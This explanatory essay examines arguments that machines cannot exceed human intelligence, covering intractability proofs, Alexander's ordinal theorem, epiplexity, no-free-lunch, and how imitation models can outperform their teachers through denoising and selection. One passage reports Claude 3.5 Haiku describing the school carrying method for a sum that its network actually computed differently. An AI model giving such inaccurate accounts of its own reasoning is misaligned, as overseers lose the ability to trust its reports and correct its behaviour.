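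Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Her data contain no errors, she can draw as many examples as she likes, and she can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. They also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so the kind of program she is looking for exists. They reason that if she fails even under these conditions, real engineers with messy data must fail too.

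Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and both are written as strings of binary digits. The number *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and stands for how complicated situations can get. Of all the possible behaviours *B*, some smaller set *B*ₛ would be human-like in situation *s*. A program that guessed at random would therefore choose a human-like behaviour with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

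Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here ε(*n*) is a small margin over chance. It may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that *n* is 100 and that the margin is 1/*n*². Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so Dr. Ingenia's program has to succeed 1.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program reliably, but her chance of finding one must not be negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

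They argue that the problem is intractable, meaning that no tractable method solves it. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which no computer will ever complete.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. In that problem, a solver sees samples that each pair a string of digits with one further digit. Either some short, fast program predicts the further digit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Although the two cases are almost as different as possible, telling them apart is intractable under a standard, unproven assumption that nearly all computer scientists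 accept.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it Hirahara's samples, with the strings as "situations" and the further digits as "behaviours", and test the program it returned on fresh samples. If a perfect predictor existed, each attempt would have a fair chance of returning a program that beats random guessing, and enough attempts would almost certainly produce one. If no good predictor existed, no program it returned could beat random guessing by a meaningful margin. She could therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

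Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers make in the next few decades will be a decoy, which looks human in loose tests but differs from people in strict ones. They accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle. But they deny that engineers could avoid the problem by building separate abilities and joining them, because if both steps were tractable, building the whole would be too.

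### The gap in the proof

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes the source of its examples partway through. The examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but Hirahara's samples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every such source. Computer scientists have known for decades that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, but this doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

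He tests the proof on other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being about people, so the same steps would "prove" that a machine cannot learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which neural networks have done since 2012. They would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, although a program can do this just by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

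Real data, by contrast, have structure. Records of human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. Researchers can design a learning system to find some kinds of structure more easily than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design particularly suited to natural images. A bias that fits the data can make a problem easy when a blind search would be hopeless. To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that no bias makes it learnable, and Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can.

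A defender might answer that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any procedure a computer can, including one designed to hide its inputs. Guerzhoy replies that it isn't obvious that people carry out arbitrary procedures. When they follow a complicated one, they write down the steps, and a learner that sees the steps has an easier task. A learner that sees only a message encrypted with a secret key will fail, as would any person.

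This objection seems decisive against the proof, but Guerzhoy says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable either. Children give some reason for optimism, because they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. A suitable bias must therefore exist, even if it took a very long time to evolve.

Even if the proof had been sound, it would have been hard to test against any actual system, because it concerns what happens as situations become more and more complicated and doesn't say at what point the difficulty becomes overwhelming. The New York Times (2025) reported on Centaur, a system similar to ChatGPT that can take the part of a human subject in psychology experiments and behave much as a person would. This is some evidence against the view that learned imitations are hopeless, though the experiments are small and tidy. Van Rooij and Guest have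 not changed their minds. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* describes a later paper in which they warn psychologists that AI models will never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought.

The proof is also about being like a human, which a superintelligence would not have to be. AlphaZero plays chess in ways that surprise world champions, and a program that matched human moves more closely would play worse.

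Van Rooij, two of her co-authors and the computer scientist Todd Wareham have a related result about science itself, which is closer to what Allen and Greaves had in mind. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) summarises it. Even with complete and error-free observations, working out which mental processes produce a given pattern of behaviour is intractable, and in some versions of the problem no procedure can do it. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, so observing behaviour may never show which one is at work. If this is right, the understanding claim is correct in that a full theory of the human mind could be a very long way off. But that would stop people from building intelligence only if they needed the theory first.

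### What people can learn from a finished machine

Interpretability researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network and run it again with some of those numbers changed. This lets people try to understand a network after they have built it.

AlphaZero is convenient to study because it learned chess without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They found many, none of which were there before training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for ideas that human players do not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

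Schut and colleagues began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and chosen one. In each position, they looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Such a pattern might represent the idea behind the choice. They then tried to teach each candidate idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had rarely picked the right move in positions of that kind, and kept the idea only if the weaker program improved on positions it had not yet seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped any idea they could describe equally well with patterns from human games.

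Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn what was left. Each solved a set of puzzles, saw the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
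| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop, apparently only to draw an enemy pawn forward one square. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual count, but comes out better because the pawn's advance has exposed the enemy king. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

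This is encouraging, but with four players and a dozen or so puzzles at each stage, luck could account for some of the gain. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and accept that the players may have partly learned to look for strange moves in general. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge in its abstract as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support so general a claim, because the researchers had selected the ideas for being teachable. The grandmasters also learned from examples, and acquired something closer to a knack than an explanation. When the researchers tried to put the ideas into words, they warned that their descriptions might not fully capture them.

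Language models are harder to study because they do so many different things. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a detailed study of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers said their tools satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then only part of what the model was doing. Companies have still kept making such models more capable.

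### What it costs not to understand

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of the theory of heat engines in 1824. Without that theory, people still built engines and made them much more powerful by trial and error, but nobody could say how efficient an engine could possibly be.

AI developers are in a somewhat similar position. They can keep improving a model by measuring whether each version does better on a test, but they have much more trouble predicting what it will do in a situation they have not tested. Similarly, someone who knows that a bridge has held every lorry so far, but not why it stands up, can't calculate whether it will hold a heavier one and would have to send one across to find out. The warning from van Rooij and colleagues about loose tests is valuable here, even though their theorem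 doesn't establish what they wanted. A system can give the expected answers for reasons quite unlike a person's, and then fail where no person would.

Control suffers for the same reason. If developers can't find the part of a network that produces a bad habit, they can only train against the behaviour they have seen, with no guarantee that the cause is gone. The model's own explanation isn't a reliable substitute, as its false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows. Ignorance probably reduces capability too, because developers waste time and computing power on ideas that a good theory would have ruled out. They can make up for much of that by running more experiments, but experiments give far less assurance about how a system will behave when it meets situations nobody thought to test.

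## Is there a mathematical proof that a mind cannot create a greater one?

Several other theorems seem more directly relevant to superintelligence than the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because they appear to limit what any mind can create, or what any computation can add to its starting data. Their mathematics is sound, so the question is whether their assumptions hold for real designers and machines.

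### A parent that always outranks its child

The theorem closest to the everyday argument comes from Samuel Alexander, a logician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Suppose a machine X creates a machine Y without help, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y claims to know is true. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves that Y must then rank below X on a certain scale of intelligence.

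Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, explains the scale with small computer programs that print other programs. The simplest is `End`, which prints nothing and has rank 0. The program `Print('End')` prints `End` and has rank 1, and `Print('Print('End')')` has rank 2. A program's rank is the smallest number greater than the ranks of all the programs it prints. A program is valid only if everything it prints is valid. This excludes, for example, a program that prints a copy of itself, because its rank would have to be greater than its own rank.

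The ranks continue beyond the whole numbers. A short loop can print `End`, then `Print('End')`, then `Print('Print('End')')`, and so on for ever. Its rank must be greater than every whole number, so it is ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. A program that prints the loop has rank ω + 1, and more ingenious programs reach ω·2, ω² and far beyond. Alexander argues that reaching much higher ranks always takes some creativity and ability to generalise, because repeating an old technique can raise the rank only by a limited amount.

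A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program the machine knows to be valid. Here, a machine "knows" a fact if it would eventually list that fact when ordered to spend eternity listing everything it knew. Alexander also assumes that the machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Imagine that Y spends eternity listing the programs it knows to be valid. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that would print the same list. X doesn't have to run P, or Y.
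2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on the list is valid.
3. A program that prints only valid programs is itself valid, so X knows that P is valid.
4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is also the definition of Y's rank. X's rank must be greater than that of any program X knows to be valid, including P, so X ranks above Y.

In effect, the parent can always name everything the child can name and then go one higher.

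Now suppose that X creates Y, Y creates Z, and so on, with each machine knowing the code and the truthfulness of the next. Each machine has a lower rank than its creator, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing for ever. From ω, for instance, the first step down must be to a whole number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. The chain must therefore end, but it can be arbitrarily long, since the first step could instead have been to a trillion. Alexander compares this to a biological principle that Darwin supported, that no line of organisms can fertilise itself for ever without an occasional cross with another individual.

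Alexander presented his theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but did not claim to have ruled one out.

### Does the theorem apply to real designers?

The theorem doesn't cover today's AI systems, because they are not truthful and their makers know it. Developers would presumably like to build truthful machines, but the theorem would cover even a perfectly truthful machine only if its maker knew it was truthful.

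A truthful machine can create one that outranks it, alone and with full knowledge of the code, if it doesn't need to know that the new machine is truthful. If X knows its own code, it can write a machine Y that starts with everything X knows, plus the assumption that every program X considers valid really is valid. Since X is truthful, the assumption is true, and so is everything Y deduces from it. Y can then write a program that prints X's whole list and conclude that this program is valid. The program has the same rank as X, so Y ranks above X. Alexander's theorem doesn't apply, because X cannot know that the assumption is true. Alexander cites a result by the logician William Reinhardt that no idealised machine of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. For the same reason, a machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy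 is truthful.

If the maker comes to trust its creation later, perhaps after years of testing, the theorem may apply, but only because the creation's work counts toward the maker's rank. X outranks Y because X can say that everything on Y's list is valid. A man whose daughter is a brilliant mathematician can likewise say that every theorem she publishes is true. If he is right, then in a sense he knows more than all her theorems, though he may be unable to prove any of them. Most people would still call her the better mathematician.

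Alexander points out that the theorem assumes a single creator. If two machines each write half of Y and keep their halves secret from each other, neither knows all of Y's code, and Y may outrank both. If they shared all their code, the theorem would apply to each of them, as it does to X. Even with secrecy, Y would rank below any earlier machine that created both of them and could work out from their code what they would build. Choosing a design at random doesn't avoid the theorem. If X picks one of several designs at random and knows that the result is truthful whichever it picks, X must know that all of them are truthful, and therefore ranks above them all.

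A machine can also learn things its maker never knew. Alexander replies that by any given moment Y will have made only a finite number of observations, so one could tell X what they were and then compare the two. But this compares Y with a better-informed X. In one of Alexander's examples, a machine accepts a large ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts has vouched for it. If Y meets a reliable professor whom X has never met, Y may outrank the actual X. X would also need to know that Y will stay truthful whatever it hears, including from unreliable professors.

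The measure doesn't account for speed, as Alexander acknowledges. A machine that needs a thousand years to recognise a program ranks equally with one that needs a second, so Y could be faster than X and better at solving practical problems but still rank lower. Alexander thinks a line of machines might look more and more capable in this way while its mathematical knowledge declined. But anyone worried or hopeful about superintelligence would care much more about the growing capability than about a decline that appears only if the machines think for ever.

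Human designers are also very far from Alexander's ideal. The developers of a neural network have all its weights, so they formally know its code, but they cannot deduce from it everything the network will do. Alexander's machines have eternity to think, so they come close to the instant grasp of consequences that Turing said nobody has. His theorem therefore gives little guidance about designers who have to find out what their systems will do.

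### Can computation add information?

Two results from information theory are closer to "garbage in, garbage out", because they concern data.

The data-processing inequality belongs to the theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, which measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the result. A witness then reports the result, and is right 90% of the time. The report removes about 0.53 bits of the uncertainty. In Shannon's theory, this is the mutual information between the coin and the report. A detective may translate the report, summarise it or feed it to a computer, but nothing he does to the report alone can raise the figure above 0.53. In symbols, if *W* is the fact of interest, *X* is the data and somebody computes *Y* from *X* alone, then

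I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*).

The detective can do better by finding a second witness. If this witness is as reliable as the first and makes mistakes independently, the two reports together remove about 0.74 bits of uncertainty.

The other limit concerns Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity K(*x*) of a string of digits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of 01 have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to write them out. If a program *f* turns *x* into a new string *f*(*x*), then

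K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a fixed constant. The reason is simple. One way to print *f*(*x*) is to join the shortest program for *x* to the shortest program for *f*, so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be much longer than both together.

These limits seem to support the data claim, that a system can't get beyond the human work it learns from. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the limits appear to mean that synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, can add nothing to the model and data that produced it. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has made a related argument about models trained in a closed loop on their own output.

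### The puzzle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's success at chess shows that the limits do not have this consequence. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that the training method also has a short description. Yet training produced a superhuman player without any human games, with a network whose tens of millions of weights take up megabytes.

Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the trained network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training program. The "random" choices made during training don't change this much, because a computer usually generates them from a short starting number, or seed. In Shannon's theory, the network contains no information at all, because a process with no randomness has only one possible result and so involves no uncertainty.

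Both theories are right about this, but they leave out the time a computation takes. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and choosing the best. There are so many lines that it would take far too long to finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of the program. By that measure, perfect chess contains less information than a beginner's book of openings. A limit on this kind of information therefore can't prevent a machine from playing better than people, because even a perfect player could satisfy it.

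Shannon's theory leaves out the time that reasoning takes. It assumes an observer with unlimited powers of reasoning, who would already know the best move in every chess position and every theorem that follows from the axioms of mathematics. Real players and mathematicians have to work these things out.

The data-processing inequality is a more serious limit on knowledge of facts that don't follow from what one already knows, such as how a coin landed. But even then, people may have used only a small part of the information in their data. Astronomers had recorded the positions of Uranus for decades before Le Verrier and Adams used its movements to work out where Neptune must be. The records already contained that information, and the inequality doesn't rule out someone with enough skill extracting it.

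### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It quantifies how much structure an observer can find in data within a given amount of computing time.

The definition starts from the idea that one can describe data in two parts, a program that captures the patterns and a record of whatever the program fails to predict. Let *X* be the data, and consider every program *P* that can calculate the probability of any possible data within a time limit *T*. The best program is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

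|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program, and it is large when the program predicts the data poorly. The epiplexity of *X* is the length of the best program. Finzi and colleagues call the remainder time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

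For a string that just repeats 01, both the program and the random remainder are tiny. For a million coin tosses, the best program is very short, because it only has to treat all results as equally likely, and nearly all of the description is random remainder. The tosses therefore contain a lot of information in Shannon's sense but almost no epiplexity. English text has both. A long program that captures grammar, facts and styles of argument is worth its length because it makes the text much easier to predict, but no program can predict every word.

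Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough version of the estimate adds up how far the network's penalty is above its final value at each step of training. The total is large if the network keeps learning for a long time, and small if it learns everything at once or never improves.

In one experiment, they used rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so a table of eight digits specifies the whole rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The networks saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Finzi and colleagues tried networks of various sizes, up to nine layers deep, and estimated the information in 100 million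 cells' worth of answers. They compared three rules:

| Rule | Effect of 48 steps | Unpredictable part | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Moves the pattern 48 cells along | Low | Low |
| 30 | Scrambles the row | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Makes moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

The networks quickly learned rule 15 completely and made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power. The three programs differ only in their tables of eight digits and do the same amount of work, yet rule 54 produced a great deal that a network could learn, while rule 30 produced only noise. Computation can therefore create learnable structure from very simple beginnings, but it doesn't always do so.

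A related experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that predicting data can take more knowledge than producing them. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a reader has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have just chosen a murderer and then planted the clues. In the experiment, they ran rule 30 for only four steps on a row of 32 cells, which a network can learn to do, and then hid up to five of the starting cells. Producing such data is easy, because a program only has to run the rule and hide some cells. But with five cells hidden there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows, and a good predictor has to eliminate the wrong ones as it sees more of the final row.

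The networks' performance was consistent with their having learned to do this. Their final penalty was the lowest possible, one bit for each hidden cell. As Finzi and colleagues hid more cells, the estimated epiplexity rose, and the computation required rose exponentially.

### How much does epiplexity prove?

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much more structure an observer may need to learn than the program behind the data contains, but they have not proved this. They did prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are correct. The logarithm grows very slowly, only doubling when the data grow from a thousand digits to a million. They explain AlphaZero's large network by analogy with the simpler systems they studied, and did not measure the epiplexity of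 its chess.

The estimates are also rough and depend on the kind of network and how well the researchers tune it. Two methods often gave figures that differed several-fold, although they tended to rank datasets in much the same order.

More learnable structure isn't necessarily more useful. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The models given the position first had to work out how the game could have reached it, and their data had higher epiplexity. After further training, these models were considerably better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

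Epiplexity can also fall when the observer has more computing power. In another test with rule 54, networks with limited power had to learn many facts about how the moving patterns behave. Above a certain threshold of power, networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, probably because they could apply the simple rule repeatedly. They no longer needed those facts, and epiplexity dropped abruptly.

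The argument that information theory rules out superhuman machines fails whether or not epiplexity is the best measure. AlphaZero's play is enough to show that a simple process can produce skills its makers lack, and the older theorems allow this because they don't account for the computation needed to work things out. Epiplexity is more useful for asking which computations are worth running. Rule 30 shows that a machine can generate an enormous amount of new data without producing anything another machine could learn from.

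### No free lunch

Some critics of superintelligence cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns how well a method does on average over all possible problems. Chollet used it to argue that general intelligence does not exist, and that an intelligence can only be good at particular kinds of problem.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a method uses the first two of three coin tosses to predict the third, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Whatever the first two tosses are, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in the other. Every method is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sequences. The same reasoning applies after a thousand heads in a row, if every possible sequence is equally likely.

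*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, objects that the real world isn't like this. After a thousand heads in a row, almost anyone would bet on another, because real sequences often have patterns. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple prediction method, puts the probability of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It gives tails a probability of 1/6 after four heads and no tails, and heads about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, and loses very little accuracy if the coin turns out to be fair.

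A person is more general still. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of about 1/3 for heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. One method can therefore be more general than another in the real world, even though no method is better over every imaginable world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, called the theorem trivial and said that using it to argue for limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

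The no free lunch theorem also implies that people do no better than octopuses, or than random guessing, when results are averaged over all possible problems. If this were a reason to think that no machine can be generally more intelligent than people, it would equally be a reason to think that people are not generally more intelligent than octopuses. Guerzhoy made a similar objection to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. But the theorem does show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that better assumptions can matter as much as more data.

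### Limits that would apply to a superintelligence

None of these theorems includes a measure of human ability, so they can't show that machines must stop near the human level. They do establish some limits that would hold for any mind, including one far more capable than ours.

The data-processing inequality means that reasoning can't replace evidence. If two untested drugs fit everything scientists know equally well, no amount of thinking will show which one works. Somebody has to test them and wait for the results. A superintelligence might choose much better experiments than people do and learn more from each one, but its progress could still be slow where experiments are slow. This argument for gradual progress is stronger in medicine than in mathematics, where a machine can prove a great deal from the axioms alone.

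Alexander's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor. If a machine of his idealised kind knows the code of a successor that ranks at least as high as itself, it can't deduce from what it already knows that the successor is truthful. If each machine in a series required such a proof before building the next, the ranks could only go down. For the ranks to go up, the machines would have to take some things on trust or rely on outside evidence, such as tests of how the successor behaves. Human developers already have to do this with the machines they build, and a machine would still have to do it however intelligent it became.

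## Can a model trained on human work surpass the people it learned from?

The data claim is most plausible for a pure imitator, a model that only learns to predict what people will write or do next, as in pretraining. If 30% of players make a particular blunder in a chess position, the ideal prediction gives it a 30% probability. A program that chooses its moves at random according to these probabilities will blunder as often as the players did.

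Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this kind of imitation never beats the best expert. They use the word "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than every one of the experts whose data it learned from. Suppose that *k* experts are equally likely to have answered any question in the data. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it, so its average score *R* is also the average of theirs:

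*R*(imitator) = [*R*(expert 1) + … + *R*(expert *k*)] / *k* ≤ *R*(best expert).

If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the imitator averages 60. A bigger network or more data of the same kind would not raise that score, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The data claim is therefore proven for a machine that imitates people exactly.

### Taking the most probable answer

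A program can also use a language model's predictions to favor the most probable answers. A setting called temperature controls how closely the program follows the predicted probabilities when it picks an answer. At a temperature of 1, it follows them exactly. At a temperature of τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The lower the temperature, the more often it picks the most probable answer, and near zero it almost always does.

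Suppose an expert finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of twenty other moves, each 3% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates the expert also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.0009 for each of the others, or 0.018 for all twenty. After rescaling, the best move has a probability of about 90%. Near zero, the model almost always finds the best move, even though the expert usually missed it. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature works for any expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random.

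Sampling at low temperature works because the expert's mistakes are spread across different wrong moves. If the expert made the same mistake 45% of the time and found the best move 40% of the time, an imitator at low temperature would make that mistake every time.

When a model learns from several experts, taking its most probable answer amounts to a vote among them. If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%. But if the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many of them vote. Voting can also lower accuracy when each judge is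 usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

"Garbage in, garbage out" is therefore wrong about scattered errors, which a vote can remove, and right about shared ones.

### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained separate networks, each with 50 million weights, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the networks only the text of the moves and the result, one character at a time, with no rules or board. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

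At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On the usual scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%, so the first network was much stronger than the players it learned from. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the first network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This makes sense because a weak player often plays reasonably for most of a game and then loses it with one bad move. Different players make these mistakes in different positions, so a vote among them would rarely choose the losing move.

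The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may be rather like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 2000 knows things that one rated 1500 doesn't, so random mistakes don't account for the whole difference between them. They found that players' choices became less varied as the rating limit rose, although they could measure this only in common positions, mostly in the opening and the endgame. It's also possible that a small network playing without a board could not get much past 1500 whoever taught it, since both successful networks stopped at about that level.

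Lichess gives new players a starting rating of 1500, so this experiment is a long way from superhuman chess. A vote can't select a move that nobody plays, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

But removing errors can help more in a long piece of work than in a single move. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, and a competent mathematician has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Only about 1% of such mathematicians would complete the proof without a mistake. If the right step is always the most popular one, a model that takes the most probable step would succeed every time. It could then complete proofs that almost none of its teachers could, using only steps they already knew.

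### How independent are people's mistakes?

People read the same books and fall for the same illusions, so their mistakes are only partly independent. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that in large studies of professional forecasters, the average or median forecast was often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster's. People may overestimate crowds because they remember the famous successes.

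AI models seem to share even more of their mistakes, which matters because developers increasingly train models on the output of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models tend to give the same wrong answer, and do so more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

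When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that when they got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the group probably contained a good deal of knowledge that a majority vote could not capture.

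This could also affect future human data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that when many people consult the same few models before forming opinions, their mistakes become correlated with the models' mistakes. A million people might then hold only a handful of independent opinions, and far fewer of their errors would cancel out in a model trained on their writing.

### Specialists and combinations

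Voting is one way a model can surpass the people it learned from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this denoising and describes two other ways. In selection, the model learns to answer each question as the people who know that subject would. In generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could.

Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. A lawyer might answer 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 60%. If each wrote half of the text on both subjects, an exact imitator would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The proof that exact imitation can't beat the best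 expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all the experts are equally likely to answer any question. Abreu and colleagues prove that exact imitation can beat both of two experts only if the one who is better on a question also tends to be the one who answers it.

To test the three routes on facts that weren't in any model's training data, the researchers took a large network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced its people, places and things with invented ones. They then created simulated experts who each believed some of the resulting facts and some falsehoods, had them write paragraphs about their beliefs, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

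In the denoising test, the experts' errors were random. A model trained on data from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical question, about twenty experts agreed on the right answer, while the other eighty gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

In the selection setting, each expert knew some subjects better than others. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on the writing of enough experts answered almost every question correctly, provided the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. People do this on many real subjects. For example, few amateurs write about contract law. But people who know little may write most of the text on diet or investment.

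Generalization was much harder. One expert might know who wrote a certain book and another might know where that author was born, but neither could say where the author of the book was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step questions of this kind that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple method that guesses from how often facts occur together. When the model could write out the intermediate answer first, its accuracy rose above 60%. The experts in this test never wrote anything false, so real data would probably make the task harder.

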